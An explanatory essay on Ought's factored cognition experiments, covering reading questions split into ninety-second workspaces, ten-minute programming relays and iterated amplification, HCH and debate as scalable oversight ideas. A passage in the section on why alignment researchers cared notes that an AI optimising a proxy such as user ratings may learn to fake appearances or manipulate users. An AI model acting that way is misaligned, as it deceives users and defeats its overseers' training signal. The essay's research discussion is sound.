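# What Ought's factored cognition experiments show about decomposing hard reasoning

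## The hypothesis Ought tested

Factored cognition means solving a complex thinking task by splitting it into small pieces and giving each piece to someone who sees little or nothing of the rest. Between 2018 and 2020 Ought, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, ran experiments with people to find out whether a group can think hard about a problem that no single member takes in as a whole. Participants answered reading questions, worked on programming puzzles and judged claims about music and film reviews, always in short turns or from short snippets of text.

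Ought loosely states the factored cognition hypothesis as the claim that people can solve complex cognitive tasks through recursive decomposition into self-contained subtasks that are easier than the original task. "Recursive" means that a subtask that is still too hard gets split again in the same way. A subtask is self-contained if someone can solve it without knowing the larger task it serves. In Ought's example of a hard physics problem, a person could solve a self-contained subtask without having seen the problem or knowing that it concerns physics. "What is the square root of 0.37?" meets this standard as written, but "Does this approach look promising?" would have to include everything the reader needs to know about the approach.

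When people divide up mental work, they usually know the overall goal. An engineer who designs the steering of an electric car knows she is helping to build a car, so she can ask the battery team a question, notice that two parts won't fit together, or drop a line of work that has stopped mattering. Factored cognition deliberately withholds this knowledge from its workers, whom Ought described in an early progress update as "individual agents who don't know the big picture".

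A textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives the example of summarising a long book. One worker hands out the chapters, the people who get them hand out pages, and nobody has to understand the entire book. These tasks form a tree, with the book at the top, then chapters, then pages. The tree's depth is its number of levels.

Ought enforced the isolation with context limits, which are caps on what one participant may see or do, set in minutes or in characters of text. Each participant worked in a workspace, a screen showing one piece of the task. The limits make a subtask hard to complete if it isn't self-contained, because ninety seconds is too short to reconstruct the missing background, but they don't guarantee that every subtask is self-contained. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a later primer for people who write decompositions as programs, uses a looser definition, in which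 the small tasks need only be "mostly independent".

### Why alignment researchers cared

Interest in decomposition came from a problem in training AI systems to do what people want. Training needs a signal that separates good behaviour from bad. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sorted tasks by where that signal could come from. The rules provide it in Go, and a person can provide it for labelling images. But no single person can show or recognise the right behaviour for setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, and the real outcome may take years to appear. Developers then tend to use a proxy, such as users' reported satisfaction, and a system that optimises the proxy hard enough may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

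Their proposal, iterated amplification, builds the signal for hard questions out of answers to easier ones. It has three steps.

1. A person receives a question and writes a subquestion that would help. A copy of the model answers it. The person writes another subquestion, and so on for a fixed number of rounds, and then composes an answer to the original question from the subanswers.
2. The developers train the model on the questions and final answers that this team produced. The model learns to give in one go what the team gave in many steps.
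3. The person starts again with copies of the improved model as helpers.

At first the model answers at random, so it can't help the person. But the person can answer some easy questions alone, and the model learns to copy those answers. The person can then handle slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones, and the model learns those answers too. If all goes well, the person working with copies of the model stays a little more capable than the model alone, and the model keeps catching up. To save human time, Christiano and his co-authors also train a second model to imitate how the person chooses subquestions and combines answers, and they use it to generate most of the training data. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the simplest version as repeatedly training a model M to imitate a human who answers questions with access to M.

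Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's public transit system. The person choosing might ask which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost splits into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. Estimating the construction cost splits again into finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs from them. The person still has to weigh cost against reliability at the end. Christiano and colleagues intend this, because the model is supposed to learn the person's values from how they combine the answers.

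Such a tree is attractive because it grows so fast. If every participant asks two subquestions, a tree of ten levels contains 1,023 workspaces and a tree of twenty levels contains more than a million. Nobody could staff a tree that large, but iterated amplification doesn't require it, because the trained model replaces whole branches and each round of training in effect adds another level underneath. Christiano and colleagues hope the end product will approximate an exponentially large team of copies of the person.

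All of this depends on decomposition, because a round of training improves the model only if a person with several copies does better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues call this their key assumption. They say a small gain is enough, such as ten copies together doing 10% better than one, even if the copies work one after another. The evidence they offer is that human organisations often outperform individuals. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the members of an organisation mostly know what they are working towards, while a copy of the model receives a subquestion and whatever context somebody thought to include.

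Christiano and colleagues trained models on five toy problems in which a hand-written algorithm took the person's place. One problem asks where an item ends up after someone repeats the same shuffle many times. The algorithm splits the question about 32 shuffles into two self-contained questions, first where the item goes after 16 shuffles and then where it goes from there after 16 more. The method worked on all five problems and was at worst modestly slower than training on the correct answers. But Christiano and colleagues write that these tests "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks", which is the question Ought set out to examine.

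HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH", rests on the same assumption and is the imagined limit of the process. Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher, explained it on the podcast AXRP (2021) as the answer a person would give if they could ask copies of themselves subquestions, and those copies could ask further copies, and so on. Nobody can build HCH, but it gives researchers a fixed case to argue about. If even an unlimited tree of careful people would get a question wrong, there is no reason to expect a model trained to imitate the tree to do better.

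The other idea is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*. Two models argue for their answers in front of a human judge, and the scheme works if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The judge follows a single line of argument through a tree of possible arguments too large for anyone to read. In the basic version, the judge sees the whole exchange. Irving and colleagues also consider a debate of a hundred statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time, and they concede that judges restricted this way may be weaker or more prone to error.

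### Why people stood in for models

In 2018 and 2019, models weren't good enough to test iterated amplification directly by running it on open-ended questions. In a 2019 update, Ought gave this as the main reason for working with human participants, and its own side projects support this. A system built on GPT-2, then a recent language model from OpenAI, split multi-part factual questions into subquestions, sent these to Google and combined the results. It answered about 30% of the questions correctly. On estimation problems, such as how many cells a certain tiny frog has, the model's decomposition steps matched those of people 15% of the time.

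OpenAI researchers had made the same argument about debate a few months earlier. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) argued that the open questions about alignment concern human rationality, emotion and bias as much as machines, and that only experiments on people can settle them. It therefore proposed using human debaters in place of models for the time being, because machine learning was "currently too primitive to do many interesting tasks" (quoted by the technology site Packt Hub). ESSEC Metalab points out in a commentary on the paper that large language models can now act as the debaters, which makes it possible to repeat this kind of experiment with models instead of people.

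Ought also had its own reason to use several people instead of one. In its earliest trials, a single user wrote out a whole tree alone. That user couldn't forget the main question while answering a subquestion, so Ought couldn't learn from these trials how much harder the work gets under true isolation. The drawback of using a group is that people misread things, get tired and differ in skill, so decomposition is only one possible reason when a group fails.

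Ought's participants split up either the work of producing an answer, called factored generation, or the work of judging an answer that someone else has produced, called factored evaluation. In Ought's example, the task is to list all the nouns in a sentence. A participant in factored generation returns the list, while a participant in factored evaluation chooses the better of two candidate answers, such as "dog" and "cat". Ought began with generation and switched to evaluation in March 2019, partly because the trees for generation grew too large. Evaluation is also closer to what is needed for training, because a judge who can reliably pick the better of two answers can serve as a reward signal.

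### Three explanations for a failure

Suppose a group of participants, each with a small piece, fails to solve a problem. Three quite different things may have gone wrong.

The failure may come from participant limits, meaning causes that better-trained people, better tools, more time or other workers would remove. For example, a restaurant kitchen might send out cold food in its opening week because the cooks lose track of each other's orders. If the same cooks manage well a month later, the early failure didn't show that cooking can't be divided among several people.

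Or the group may have failed because splitting the task works but takes more labour than anyone could supply. Anyone can compare two seating plans for a wedding, so in principle a crowd could find the best plan for twenty guests by comparing them all, but twenty guests in twenty chairs allow about 2.4 quintillion plans. A milder form of the same problem is overhead, the extra labour that splitting adds compared with one person doing the whole task. If people fail for lack of labour, that is weak evidence against iterated amplification, which is meant to train a model to replace the branches that take the most labour.

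The last possibility is a barrier of principle, meaning that some steps of hard reasoning cannot be done by anyone who sees only a small piece of the problem, however much labour is spent. Suppose three hundred readers each get one page of a detective novel, and the clue on page 40 is a remark about the weather. The reader of page 40 has no reason to report it, and the reader of the last page doesn't know it exists. A defender of decomposition would reply that the last reader can send questions back ("does anyone mention rain?"), and that with enough questions the problem becomes one of labour rather than principle. That may be right, but somebody still has to think of asking about rain. An exercise from the middle of a mathematics textbook is a more serious candidate. Readers usually reach it after weeks of easier exercises, which give them habits of thought that are hard to write down and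 that a newcomer can't absorb in fifteen minutes.

Ought (2018) reported that Derek Elkins, one of its engineers, had taught its question-answering software to evaluate expressions of the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that can express any computation. He worked through two small expressions by hand, in small question-and-answer steps, and the software could then evaluate every later expression by reusing those steps. So a tree of small questions can carry out any procedure that somebody has already spelled out, and if decomposition has a limit in principle, it lies somewhere other than computation itself. It remains open whether people who each work on a small piece can find the procedure, and whether they can judge the steps that nobody knows how to spell out.

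The explanations predict different results. If the barrier comes from participants' limits, it should shrink with practice and better software. If decomposition takes too much work, few trees should get finished, but those that do should give right answers. If the barrier is fundamental, skilled people with ample time should keep failing at the same kind of step, and so should any other worker who sees no more than they did.

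Ought ran four experiments relevant to this hypothesis. It called the first two exploratory, meaning that it ran them to refine its methods and did not expect substantial evidence either way. The third was its first experiment in factored evaluation. In the fourth, Ought (2020) went further than ordinary debate by showing each judge only one step of an argument. The tasks came from the SAT (an American college entrance test), Project Euler (a website of mathematical programming puzzles), and published reviews of albums and films.

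| Experiment | Date | Task | Context limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | About November and December 2018 | Answer SAT reading comprehension questions | Usually 90 seconds per workspace |
| Programming relay | September to November 2018 | Solve Project Euler puzzles | 10 minutes per person |
| A judge and two experts | From March 2019 | Decide which of two answers about a Pitchfork album review is the honest one | 650 characters of reading per judge |
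| Arguments in steps | Published January 2020 | Decide whether a claim about a Roger Ebert film review is true | One step of the argument per judge |

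## Reading questions split into ninety-second pieces

Ought had meant to put off serious experiments until its software could automate participants' repetitive work. During 2018 it decided that it should already have run a cheap, basic test with several people. It planned to use about five participants, with a human manager handing out the pieces. The manager's job proved harder than expected, so Zak Miller, a contract web developer, wrote a scheduler to do it automatically.

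With the scheduler in place, Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions over two months in an app called Mosaic. Each had 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI) and similar organisations. All but one session used SAT reading questions, which are multiple-choice questions about a short passage. In every session except the last, participants had a time limit, generally 90 seconds per workspace. Participants spent about 50 hours in total, including time spent discussing strategy and giving feedback.

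People from these organisations could surely answer an SAT reading question alone, so a lack of ability can't explain a failure in Mosaic. They also knew what the experiments were for. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's co-founder, later said he chose a small, informed group because it is easy to do busywork without learning anything about the real question. He wanted feedback on the setup more than he wanted data.

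### One question on its way through Mosaic

Suppose the passage comes from a memoir in which a woman describes her late father's workshop, and the question is why she mentions that the clock on the wall has stopped. (The example and its numbers are invented, but the process is the one Mosaic uses.) The question becomes the root of a tree and starts with a time budget of six minutes.

The scheduler shows Anna the root workspace. She spends one minute reading it and writing three subquestions: "What does [passage] say about the clock?", "How does the narrator of [passage] feel about her father?" and "What else in [passage] is broken?" The square brackets make the passage available to other workspaces in Mosaic, so Anna doesn't have to copy it out. She gives each subquestion 90 seconds of her budget, which leaves 30 seconds for the end.

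Three other people now get one subquestion each. Ben gets the one about the father. He can open the passage but doesn't know that the root question is about a clock. If 90 seconds is too short, he can split his question again and pass on part of his remaining time. Otherwise he types "She admired him, but he frightened her", and his answer appears in the root workspace below the subquestion. The scheduler holds back the root workspace until all three answers are in. Then someone has 30 seconds to pick an option.

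That someone doesn't have to be Anna. If her timer paused while she waited, she would get extra time to think, which would defeat the purpose of the limit. In *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a design review from March 2018, Ought therefore preferred to give the waiting workspace to a new person. That person relies on whatever notes the last one left, so anything Anna understood but didn't write down is lost.

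The isolation in these sessions was still incomplete. The second session, for example, had five root questions, each with its own tree, and the scheduler spread the work evenly across them. An hour has room for forty 90-second turns, so with so few people, the same person would almost certainly return to the same tree and could remember more of the passage than any one workspace required. This should have made the task easier than true factored cognition.

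### Six to twenty-four times as long

Participants finished only a few of the questions they attempted, which Ought blamed on a lack of time. Sessions lasted one hour, but a reading question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least 1 to 2 hours with factored cognition, or at least 6 to 24 times as long.

Ought doesn't make clear whether it means hours on the clock or hours of labour. If it means labour, the range is unchanged, but if it means clock time, the labour was greater because several people were working in parallel. The overhead would have been 42 to 240 times if all 7 to 10 participants had worked on one question throughout, but they divided their attention among several. Ought's remark that the one-hour limit stopped them from finishing suggests clock time. But 7 to 10 people sharing five questions for an hour could spend an average of at most 1.4 to 2 hours of labour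 on each, which fits the labour reading just as well.

The labour depends on the size of the tree. If every workspace above the bottom level asks *b* subquestions and the tree has *d* levels, the number of workspaces is

N = 1 + b + b² + … + b^(d−1) = (b^d − 1) / (b − 1), for b greater than 1.

With three subquestions per workspace, a four-level tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 workspaces, which take one hour of labour at 90 seconds each. A fifth level raises the total to 121 workspaces and about three hours. One person answering alone in 5 to 10 minutes uses the time of three to seven workspaces, so the tree takes more labour than a single reader once it has a third level.

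Clock time grows much more slowly, because people can work on neighbouring subquestions at the same time. Only workspaces on the same path from top to bottom have to be done in sequence, so the four-level tree could in theory take six minutes. But that would require 27 people for the bottom level alone, and Ought had at most ten.

Much of the overhead probably comes from extra reading and writing. A lone reader reads the passage once and remembers it, but each participant in Mosaic has to understand a stranger's question, find the relevant part of the passage, and write an answer that another stranger can use. Participants in Ought's programming relay faced similar overhead every time they took over someone else's half-finished work.

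### What Ought wanted to change

The 90-second limit forced people to split up the work, but it also made them frantic, which may have made the questions unnecessarily hard. Ought became more hopeful about limiting text instead, for example to 400 characters, or about 70 words, in and out of each workspace. Someone who sees only 400 characters of a memoir can think about them all afternoon without learning what the rest says, so a text limit keeps people isolated without rushing them. To the extent that participants failed because they were rushed, the cause was a participant limit that the experimenters had imposed. A single session without the time constraints is too little to tell how much this explains. But under a character limit, a whole passage no longer fits into one workspace, so people have to divide up the reading as well, and the trees may grow.

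Miller also added oracles to Mosaic to limit costs. An oracle is a participant with an unlimited budget and full background information. Oracles directly answer the subquestions that would provide the least evidence about decomposition. People can presumably find what the passage says about the clock, for example, so an oracle can answer that and leave the others more time for the narrator's feelings. But somebody has to guess in advance which subquestions are routine. An oracle who knows the root question can also work out what a badly worded subquestion was meant to ask, which Ben couldn't do. A right answer from a tree with oracles is therefore weaker evidence for decomposition than one from a tree without them.

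Splitting questions well is also a skill. Ought came to prefer having mostly the same people each week, so they could improve and revise their strategies together. It also dropped some early rules that restricted participants, such as one against using all their available time, and let them do anything Mosaic allowed. With both changes, Ought treated the failures as a result of participants' limits.

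A stable team does make the test a little less clear, though. Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* describes a worker who helps for 15 minutes and never comes back. It allows instructions and training beforehand, so practice is within the rules. But people who have spent weeks on SAT questions know things about them that aren't in any workspace, and they would have to start again with another kind of problem.

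Norms are harder to classify. For example, Ben has to decide whether to use all of his 90 seconds or hand back the 40 he can't use well. Participants proposed rules for such cases but hadn't yet reached a set that everyone consistently endorsed and followed. That looks partly like a participant limit, since a group can agree on a rule and practise it. Part of the problem also comes from the splitting itself, because the right choice depends on what those 40 seconds would be worth elsewhere in the tree, and Ben can't see the rest of the tree. Any fixed rule will therefore waste some time, even if everyone follows it.

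Stuhlmüller was reluctant to draw conclusions from the sessions, but he wrote in Ought's progress update that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". He felt confident that the participants could learn to solve SAT reading questions reliably with a bit more practice and more total time per question. He noted, however, that their progress had taken practice on this specific problem, and he warned that the sessions were exploratory and had probably not reached the central difficulty of factored cognition.

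His caution seems right. Trees would run out of time if splitting up a question added a lot of extra work, so an unfinished tree is little evidence of whether any step was impossible. The finished trees show that some reading questions can be answered in pieces. But any of the participants could have answered them faster alone, so these trees can't show that a group working in pieces can do more than one of its members, which iterated amplification requires.

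### Any computation, from two worked examples

Alongside the sessions, Ought looked for more theoretical limits. It had already argued in its taxonomy that people answering small questions can in principle carry out any computation. They could imitate a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape. Each person would perform one step and need to see only the current spot on the tape. Derek Elkins's lambda-calculus demonstration turned this kind of argument into a working program called Affable.

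The method depends on pointers, which are labels such as #1 that each stand for a piece of data until somebody opens them. In Ought's example, a person receives the question "What is the length of list #1?" and first asks whether #1 is empty. If it is, she answers 0. Otherwise, she asks for the rest of the list after the first item, asks how long that is, and has 1 added to the result. She never looks at the items themselves, so the same actions work for every list. The software records her actions, and once she has handled one empty list and one non-empty list, it can apply the same procedure to a list of any length.

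Elkins did this for the CEK machine, a standard procedure for evaluating expressions of the lambda calculus. The machine tracks the expression it is working on, the values of the variables so far, and what remains to be done with the result. An expression can only be a variable, a function, or a function applied to an input, so a short list of rules covers every case.

The first of the two expressions he worked through, (λx.x)(λy.y), applies a function that returns its input unchanged to another such function. The second, (λx.λy.x)(λw.w)(λz.z), applies a function that takes two inputs and returns the first, so the procedure has to skip the newer input to find the older one. Ought reports that Affable could then handle other expressions without help, including exponentiation with numbers encoded as functions, and infinite loops. Elkins checked the result by reading the recorded actions as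 program code.

Even a correct procedure may take too many steps to be practical. Elkins already knew the rules of the CEK machine and only had to follow them, but nobody has a comparable set of rules for telling whether a narrator sounds fond or resentful. Most readers can hear the difference, but they may not be able to explain how, and a procedure has to be stated before it can go into a tree.

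Stuhlmüller later conceded that there was "a bit of a sleight of hand" in the decompositions he had shown in a 2018 talk, because they dealt with concrete problems, such as estimating a quantity from rough guesses about its parts. For problems far beyond the person overseeing the tree, people would in effect have to write down general procedures for learning and for reasoning with concepts, which he thought harder to get right. Ought also acknowledged that if short tasks could be combined to solve any problem, then anything that takes a person years of learning could be done without that learning. Ought thought it reasonable to expect that some things can't be.

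### How caching was meant to pay for large trees

Ought introduces factored cognition with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes and 100 assistants who are copies of you, and each assistant has 100 more. By the formula above, that makes 10,101 workspaces on three levels. A fourth level raises the total to 1,010,101. At 15 minutes each, those workspaces would take about 250,000 hours, or more than 120 years of full-time work. Ought was willing to consider such numbers because it expected machines to take over most of the work.

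The first step was caching, in which the software stores what a person did in a workspace and repeats it whenever an identical workspace comes up. Ought's *Patchwork*, the predecessor of Affable, did this on the assumption that a person always acts the same way when they see the same thing. Caching is reasonable for list lengths, where pointers hide everything that varies. It would help much less with the memoir, because few other passages will lead anyone to ask about a stopped clock.

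Time budgets make answers even harder to reuse. If a workspace displays its remaining budget, the software treats the same question with 80 seconds left and with 90 seconds left as two different workspaces and can't reuse the answer. Ought expected this to reduce the savings substantially. It suggested rounding the displayed budget to the nearest power of ten, hiding it behind a pointer, or replacing exact matching with a system that predicts what a person would do in a similar case. The reuse problem is another reason to prefer character limits, which can be the same in every workspace.

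Even a cache that handled nine out of ten workspaces in the four-level tree of assistants would leave about 101,000 for people, so the larger savings would have to come from iterated amplification. Stuhlmüller wrote that the full tree would have to "remain implicit".

Mosaic had none of this in 2018. Its participants did every step by hand, except those they left to an oracle, so the overhead of 6 to 24 times reflects splitting the work before any automation. Larger trees were even slower, and one that Ought ran later took two months.

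## Programming problems passed on every ten minutes

In Relay, Ought's other exploratory experiment, players worked on a programming problem one after another rather than in a tree. Each player had ten minutes and could see only the notes and code that earlier players had left. Buck Shlegeris, an AI alignment researcher, suggested the game. In his version, the first player receives the problem by email and has ten minutes to write the email that the second player will receive, and so on until someone finds the answer. Ben Goldhaber, a contractor at Ought, built a small web app for it and ran the experiment from September to November 2018.

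The problems came from Project Euler, and they need a mathematical idea as well as working code. A simple one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. There are six ways for 5 (4+1, 3+2, 3+1+1, 2+2+1, 2+1+1+1 and 1+1+1+1+1) and about 190 million for 100. A program can count the sums for small numbers first and build the larger counts from them, but someone has to think of this method before anyone can write the program.

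Players shared a Google document for notes and a browser-based code editor. The first player started with only the problem. When each player's ten minutes ran out, someone who had never seen the work took over the document and the code. The relay ended when a player computed the right answer, which Project Euler could confirm automatically.

Mosaic required participants to work in questions and subquestions, but Relay left the method open because Ought wanted to see what strategies people would find for themselves. Players were free to read the whole problem and everything their predecessors had written. Only the time limit kept them from understanding the problem as a whole, and Ought expected it to be enough to stop most players. If a problem takes ten minutes to understand, a player can contribute only by doing a smaller task that an earlier player has set out.

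### About seven turns per problem

At the end of 2018, Ought reported 98 sign-ups and 281 attempts at 40 problems, totaling about 47 hours. Players solved four of the problems. A later count gives 103 programmers and 48 hours, with the same number of problems and solutions.

Each problem got so little time that four out of forty is not a clear failure. The 281 turns come to about seven per problem, or 70 minutes. Ought estimated that one of its players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes. The average relay therefore had about as much labour as one person would need for one of the harder problems, with almost nothing left for overhead. On a problem that takes one person 35 minutes, the relay could have used twice the solo labour. At six times the solo labour, the low end of what Ought saw in Mosaic, the problems would have needed 2 to 9 hours each.

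The turns were also spread unevenly. Only 25 problems had at least five attempts, so the other 15 got 40 minutes at most and are better described as abandoned than failed. The average person who signed up played fewer than three turns, and since a smaller group did much of the work, many must have played only once or twice. Ought noticed that people needed several attempts to get a feel for the game, so the typical player left before reaching that point.

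Players solved some problems quickly. Prize Strings took them three turns, or at most half an hour. If one person working alone would have needed 20 minutes, the relay took no more than 1.5 times as long. The problem asks how many possible 30-day attendance records would win a schoolchild a prize, if being late twice or absent three days in a row loses it. A program that goes through the days in order only has to track whether the child has already been late and how many days in a row she has just missed. This left players very little to explain to the next person, which probably helped.

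### When reading fills the turn

A simple model shows why the length of a turn matters so much. Suppose a turn lasts T minutes and a new player needs r minutes to read the problem, the notes and the code. That leaves T − r minutes for useful work. If the problem takes W minutes of useful work, the relay needs W / (T − r) turns, and the total labour is

L = W × T / (T − r).

The overhead is the fraction T / (T − r). It stays low while r is small and then rises steeply. For a ten-minute turn and a problem that takes an hour of useful work:

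| Reading time | Useful time per turn | Turns needed | Total labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 6 minutes | 10 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 7 minutes | 3 minutes | 20 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 8 minutes | 2 minutes | 30 | 5 hours |
| 9 minutes | 1 minute | 60 | 10 hours |
| 10 minutes | None | No number is enough | No amount is enough |

If players spend four minutes of each ten-minute turn reading, a relay of seven turns leaves 42 minutes for useful work. If they spend seven minutes reading, it leaves only 21, enough to finish only the easiest problems in Ought's range. Too little working time could therefore explain a result like four out of forty, even if no step was too hard to split off.

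In practice, reading time also grows as the relay goes on, because every player adds notes that the next one must read. If the problem takes two minutes to read and each player's notes take another half a minute, the first player has eight minutes left to work, the second has seven and a half, and the seventeenth has none. The relay gets 68 minutes of work in total, no matter how many more people join. If the reading times for the problem and each player's notes stayed the same, doubling the turns to twenty minutes would raise the total to 333 minutes, almost five times as much.

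One player later said that on some problems they could follow the solution so far and continue it. On others, they found a ten-page document of things people had tried, with no clear next step. A few times, they spent the whole ten minutes reading and had no time left even to restate the problem.

A player can keep such a relay going by shortening the notes. If she uses her turn to cut the notes from four minutes of reading to one, each player after her has three more minutes to work on the problem. But she has to do it early, because a player who needs all ten minutes to read has no time to shorten anything.

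The model also shows that the possible causes of failure are easy to confuse. If the notes are long because people write badly, the cause is a participant limit. If the notes are as short as they can be and still take eight minutes to read, the cause is overhead, and a longer relay would solve the problem. A relay in which reading takes the full ten minutes will fail no matter how many turns it has. Eleven-minute turns might fix it, even though the failure looks like a barrier of principle. A true barrier of principle would need a step that nobody can explain in a piece of reasonable size.

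### Forty-one players and one wrong line

The longest relay had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers. That was more than four times what Ought expected even a slow solver to need, so the relay didn't simply lack working time. In a step number, neighbouring digits always differ by one, as in 45656. A pandigital number contains every digit from 0 to 9. The players had to count the numbers below a certain size that are both.

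The players' program used a bitmask, a row of true-or-false markers that record which digits have appeared. One line wrongly set the marker for a number's first digit to false, and the error was still there when the last player finished. Ought thought this bug probably contributed to the failure, because it was hard to find in ten minutes in a problem of this size and complexity.

The smallest pandigital step number, 9876543210, is also the only one with ten digits. Its 9 appears only at the start, so a program with this bug should miss the 9 and leave the number out. A player who ran the program on ten-digit numbers and knew that the answer should be 1 could have seen the error within a turn. She would still have had to find the faulty line, but she could have left the failing example for the next player, who would then have had a well-defined task. This suggests that the players needed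 a habit of testing more than an overview of the problem. However, the player who met the ten-page document said that finding a bug often takes an understanding of both the problem and the code, and none of the 41 had time for both.

People can sometimes find a bug without that understanding if asked the right small question. In *Exploring Microtask Crowdsourcing as a Means of Fault Localization*, Adriano and van der Hoek (2016) took eight faulty methods (short named blocks of code) from four open-source Java projects and showed them to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. A worker learned how the program had failed and then answered a question about one element of the method, such as whether a certain loop might be related to the failure. The questions all came from four templates, and each received 20 answers. Together, the answers located all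 eight faults.

The faults were common ones, such as a wrong variable or a missing condition, and most of the methods had between 7 and 33 lines. The most accurate group of workers picked out all ten faulty lines along with 24 correct ones, which would leave a programmer 34 lines to check instead of 211. But every fault lay within a single method, and Adriano and van der Hoek left out any that would have required looking across the program. They had also chosen the right method beforehand, while relay players had to decide for themselves where to look. The 41 relay players also worked one after another instead of giving independent answers to the same question.

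Another relay nearly solved its problem, A Scoop of Blancmange, in which players had to calculate part of the area under a bumpy curve that looks like the pudding, to eight decimal places. After 13 attempts, their answer was off by 0.00000001, in the last digit that Project Euler checks. They had evidently understood the problem and written a program for it, but needed slightly more precision. Seven people who worked on a problem called Empty Chairs also made a good deal of progress without reaching an answer, and a count of solved problems leaves out the progress on both.

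### What helped the next player

The player who met the ten-page document made the most progress when there was a clear next step. In one of the problems about prime numbers, a previous player had worked out that solving it required a fast primality test, a function that returns whether a number is prime. This is a self-contained subtask in Ought's sense, because a programmer can write the function in ten minutes without knowing what it is for and can check it on 7 and 9. The next player doesn't have to read how it works.

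But somebody had to notice that a fast primality test was missing. That player had to understand the problem well enough to split it, and couldn't rely on anyone having prepared a small task. On many problems, finding this first useful split must have been the step that took more than ten minutes.

Ought listed the techniques players came up with that seemed to make the handover easier. Players spent part of a turn planning the next person's turn, by tidying the notes and restating the problem in simpler terms. They also wrote tests for each part of the solution, and kept a list of tasks that showed which were ready to start and which somebody first had to make more concrete. In early rounds they began to label their notes with square brackets and strike through ideas that hadn't worked, so newcomers could see what to skip. On a problem called Prime Triples Geometric Sequence, where the document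 had become a mess, they spent some later rounds only on cleaning it up and writing out next steps.

Shlegeris anticipated some of this. His description of the game includes a running list of tasks, such as "investigate approach A, write a summary of how promising it is", and players who only condense their predecessors' memos. In at least one Relay document, players came up with a similar rule themselves and wrote it down for later players.

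Someone who has ten minutes with a puzzle instinctively wants to solve it, but the relay does better if they do a little and leave the work in good order. This is why Ought thought players needed several attempts to learn the game. It is also hard to trust a stranger's code, since players had no way to know whether an earlier player had introduced a bug, and sometimes one had.

### Why Ought drew no firm conclusion

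Ought never had people solve the same problems alone under the same conditions, so the 20 to 90 minutes are an expectation and not a measurement. Players' skill varied a lot, and some couldn't have solved these problems alone even with unlimited time. When a relay that includes such players fails, the cause may be unrelated to splitting up the work. Ought concluded only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient at Project Euler problems than one person working normally, and acknowledged that practice might change this.

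When later asked what the experiment had taught him about the larger scientific question, Goldhaber said there wasn't much to conclude, because the groups had found the problems hard and it was unclear whether this was due to the choice of problems, the make-up of the teams, the software or something else. He thought he had mainly gained a sense of what kind of software and strategy such work requires. Ought began running Relay with fixed teams so that participants wouldn't be working with strangers, but it had stopped work on the project by 2020.

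Goldhaber's verdict seems right for the 40 problems as a whole, but the individual relays are more informative. Prize Strings shows that a relay can add little overhead when there is little to hand over. The 41-player chain shows that extra labour doesn't help if nobody checks the work that later players build on. A better-organised group could have taken every step in both relays.

### Developers who see one function at a time

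If Relay failed because of its players and tools, programmers with better tools and well-prepared subtasks should do better. Software researchers have tested a similar approach called microtask programming, in which developers complete short, self-contained tasks without knowing the rest of the project.

In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*, Aghayi and LaToza compared crowd work with solo work, a comparison Relay lacked. They randomly assigned 28 developers to work either alone or in one of two crowds of seven. Everyone had 205 minutes to program parts of the same online shop. Developers who worked alone used their normal tools and could see the whole codebase of about 2,000 lines. Those in a crowd saw one function at a time, with a description of what it should do. They picked one behaviour that was still missing, wrote a test for it and then wrote the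 code, all within 15 minutes. Other members of the crowd reviewed the result.

A crowd got an average of 29.5 of the 39 required behaviours to work, while a developer working alone managed about 5. Crowds completed 1.2 behaviours per hour of labour and lone developers completed 1.6, so crowds needed about 1.3 times as much labour per behaviour. Independent reviewers found no significant difference in code quality. Shlegeris had guessed that relays would take less than twice the normal labour when programming the visible parts of apps, where the next step is usually obvious. The shop's server code isn't quite the kind of programming he meant, but the result is in line with his guess and far below the overhead in Mosaic.

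The crowds also finished their first task after 44 minutes, compared with 164 for developers working alone. This overstates the crowds' advantage, because their first task had about seven lines of code and the solo developers' had 51. A fairer comparison is the time until the first line of code, which was 39 minutes for the crowds and 52 for the solo developers.

Reading time explains part of the result. After the tutorials, a crowd member took about 7 minutes to write a line after opening the first task, and 12 minutes to finish the task. The average developer would not have finished within Relay's ten-minute limit. Those who worked alone took 45 minutes to write their first line, much of it spent setting up tools and finding their way around the code. If they had passed the codebase on every ten minutes without better notes, none of them would have written anything.

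Reviewing also caught many mistakes. Crowd members rejected about 40% of the contributions they reviewed, and only 54% of the submitted code remained at the end. Relay had no such check, and a wrong line could go uncorrected for 41 turns.

This supports the view that participant limits caused much of Relay's trouble, but only in the work that remains after a problem has been divided. Aghayi and LaToza had divided the shop into functions and described each one before the developers arrived, and they didn't count the time this took. They also had only two crowds, whose members could ask each other questions. Server code for a shop is routine, and hardly any of the functions needs a new idea once it has been described. Relay's players had to find the pieces themselves, which is often most of the difficulty of a Project Euler problem.

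One industrial project gives some idea of how much work the preparation takes. *Can Microtask Programming Work in Industry?* (Saito and Aghayi, 2020) describes a web application that developers at a large telecommunications company built in their slack time. According to Aghayi and LaToza, a designer and an engineer first spent two weeks analysing the requirements and preparing the descriptions, and six workers then built the application over four weeks. Some of the work in those first two weeks was design that any project needs, so not all of it was overhead. But the preparation still required two people who knew the whole project, so that others could complete their pieces without that knowledge.

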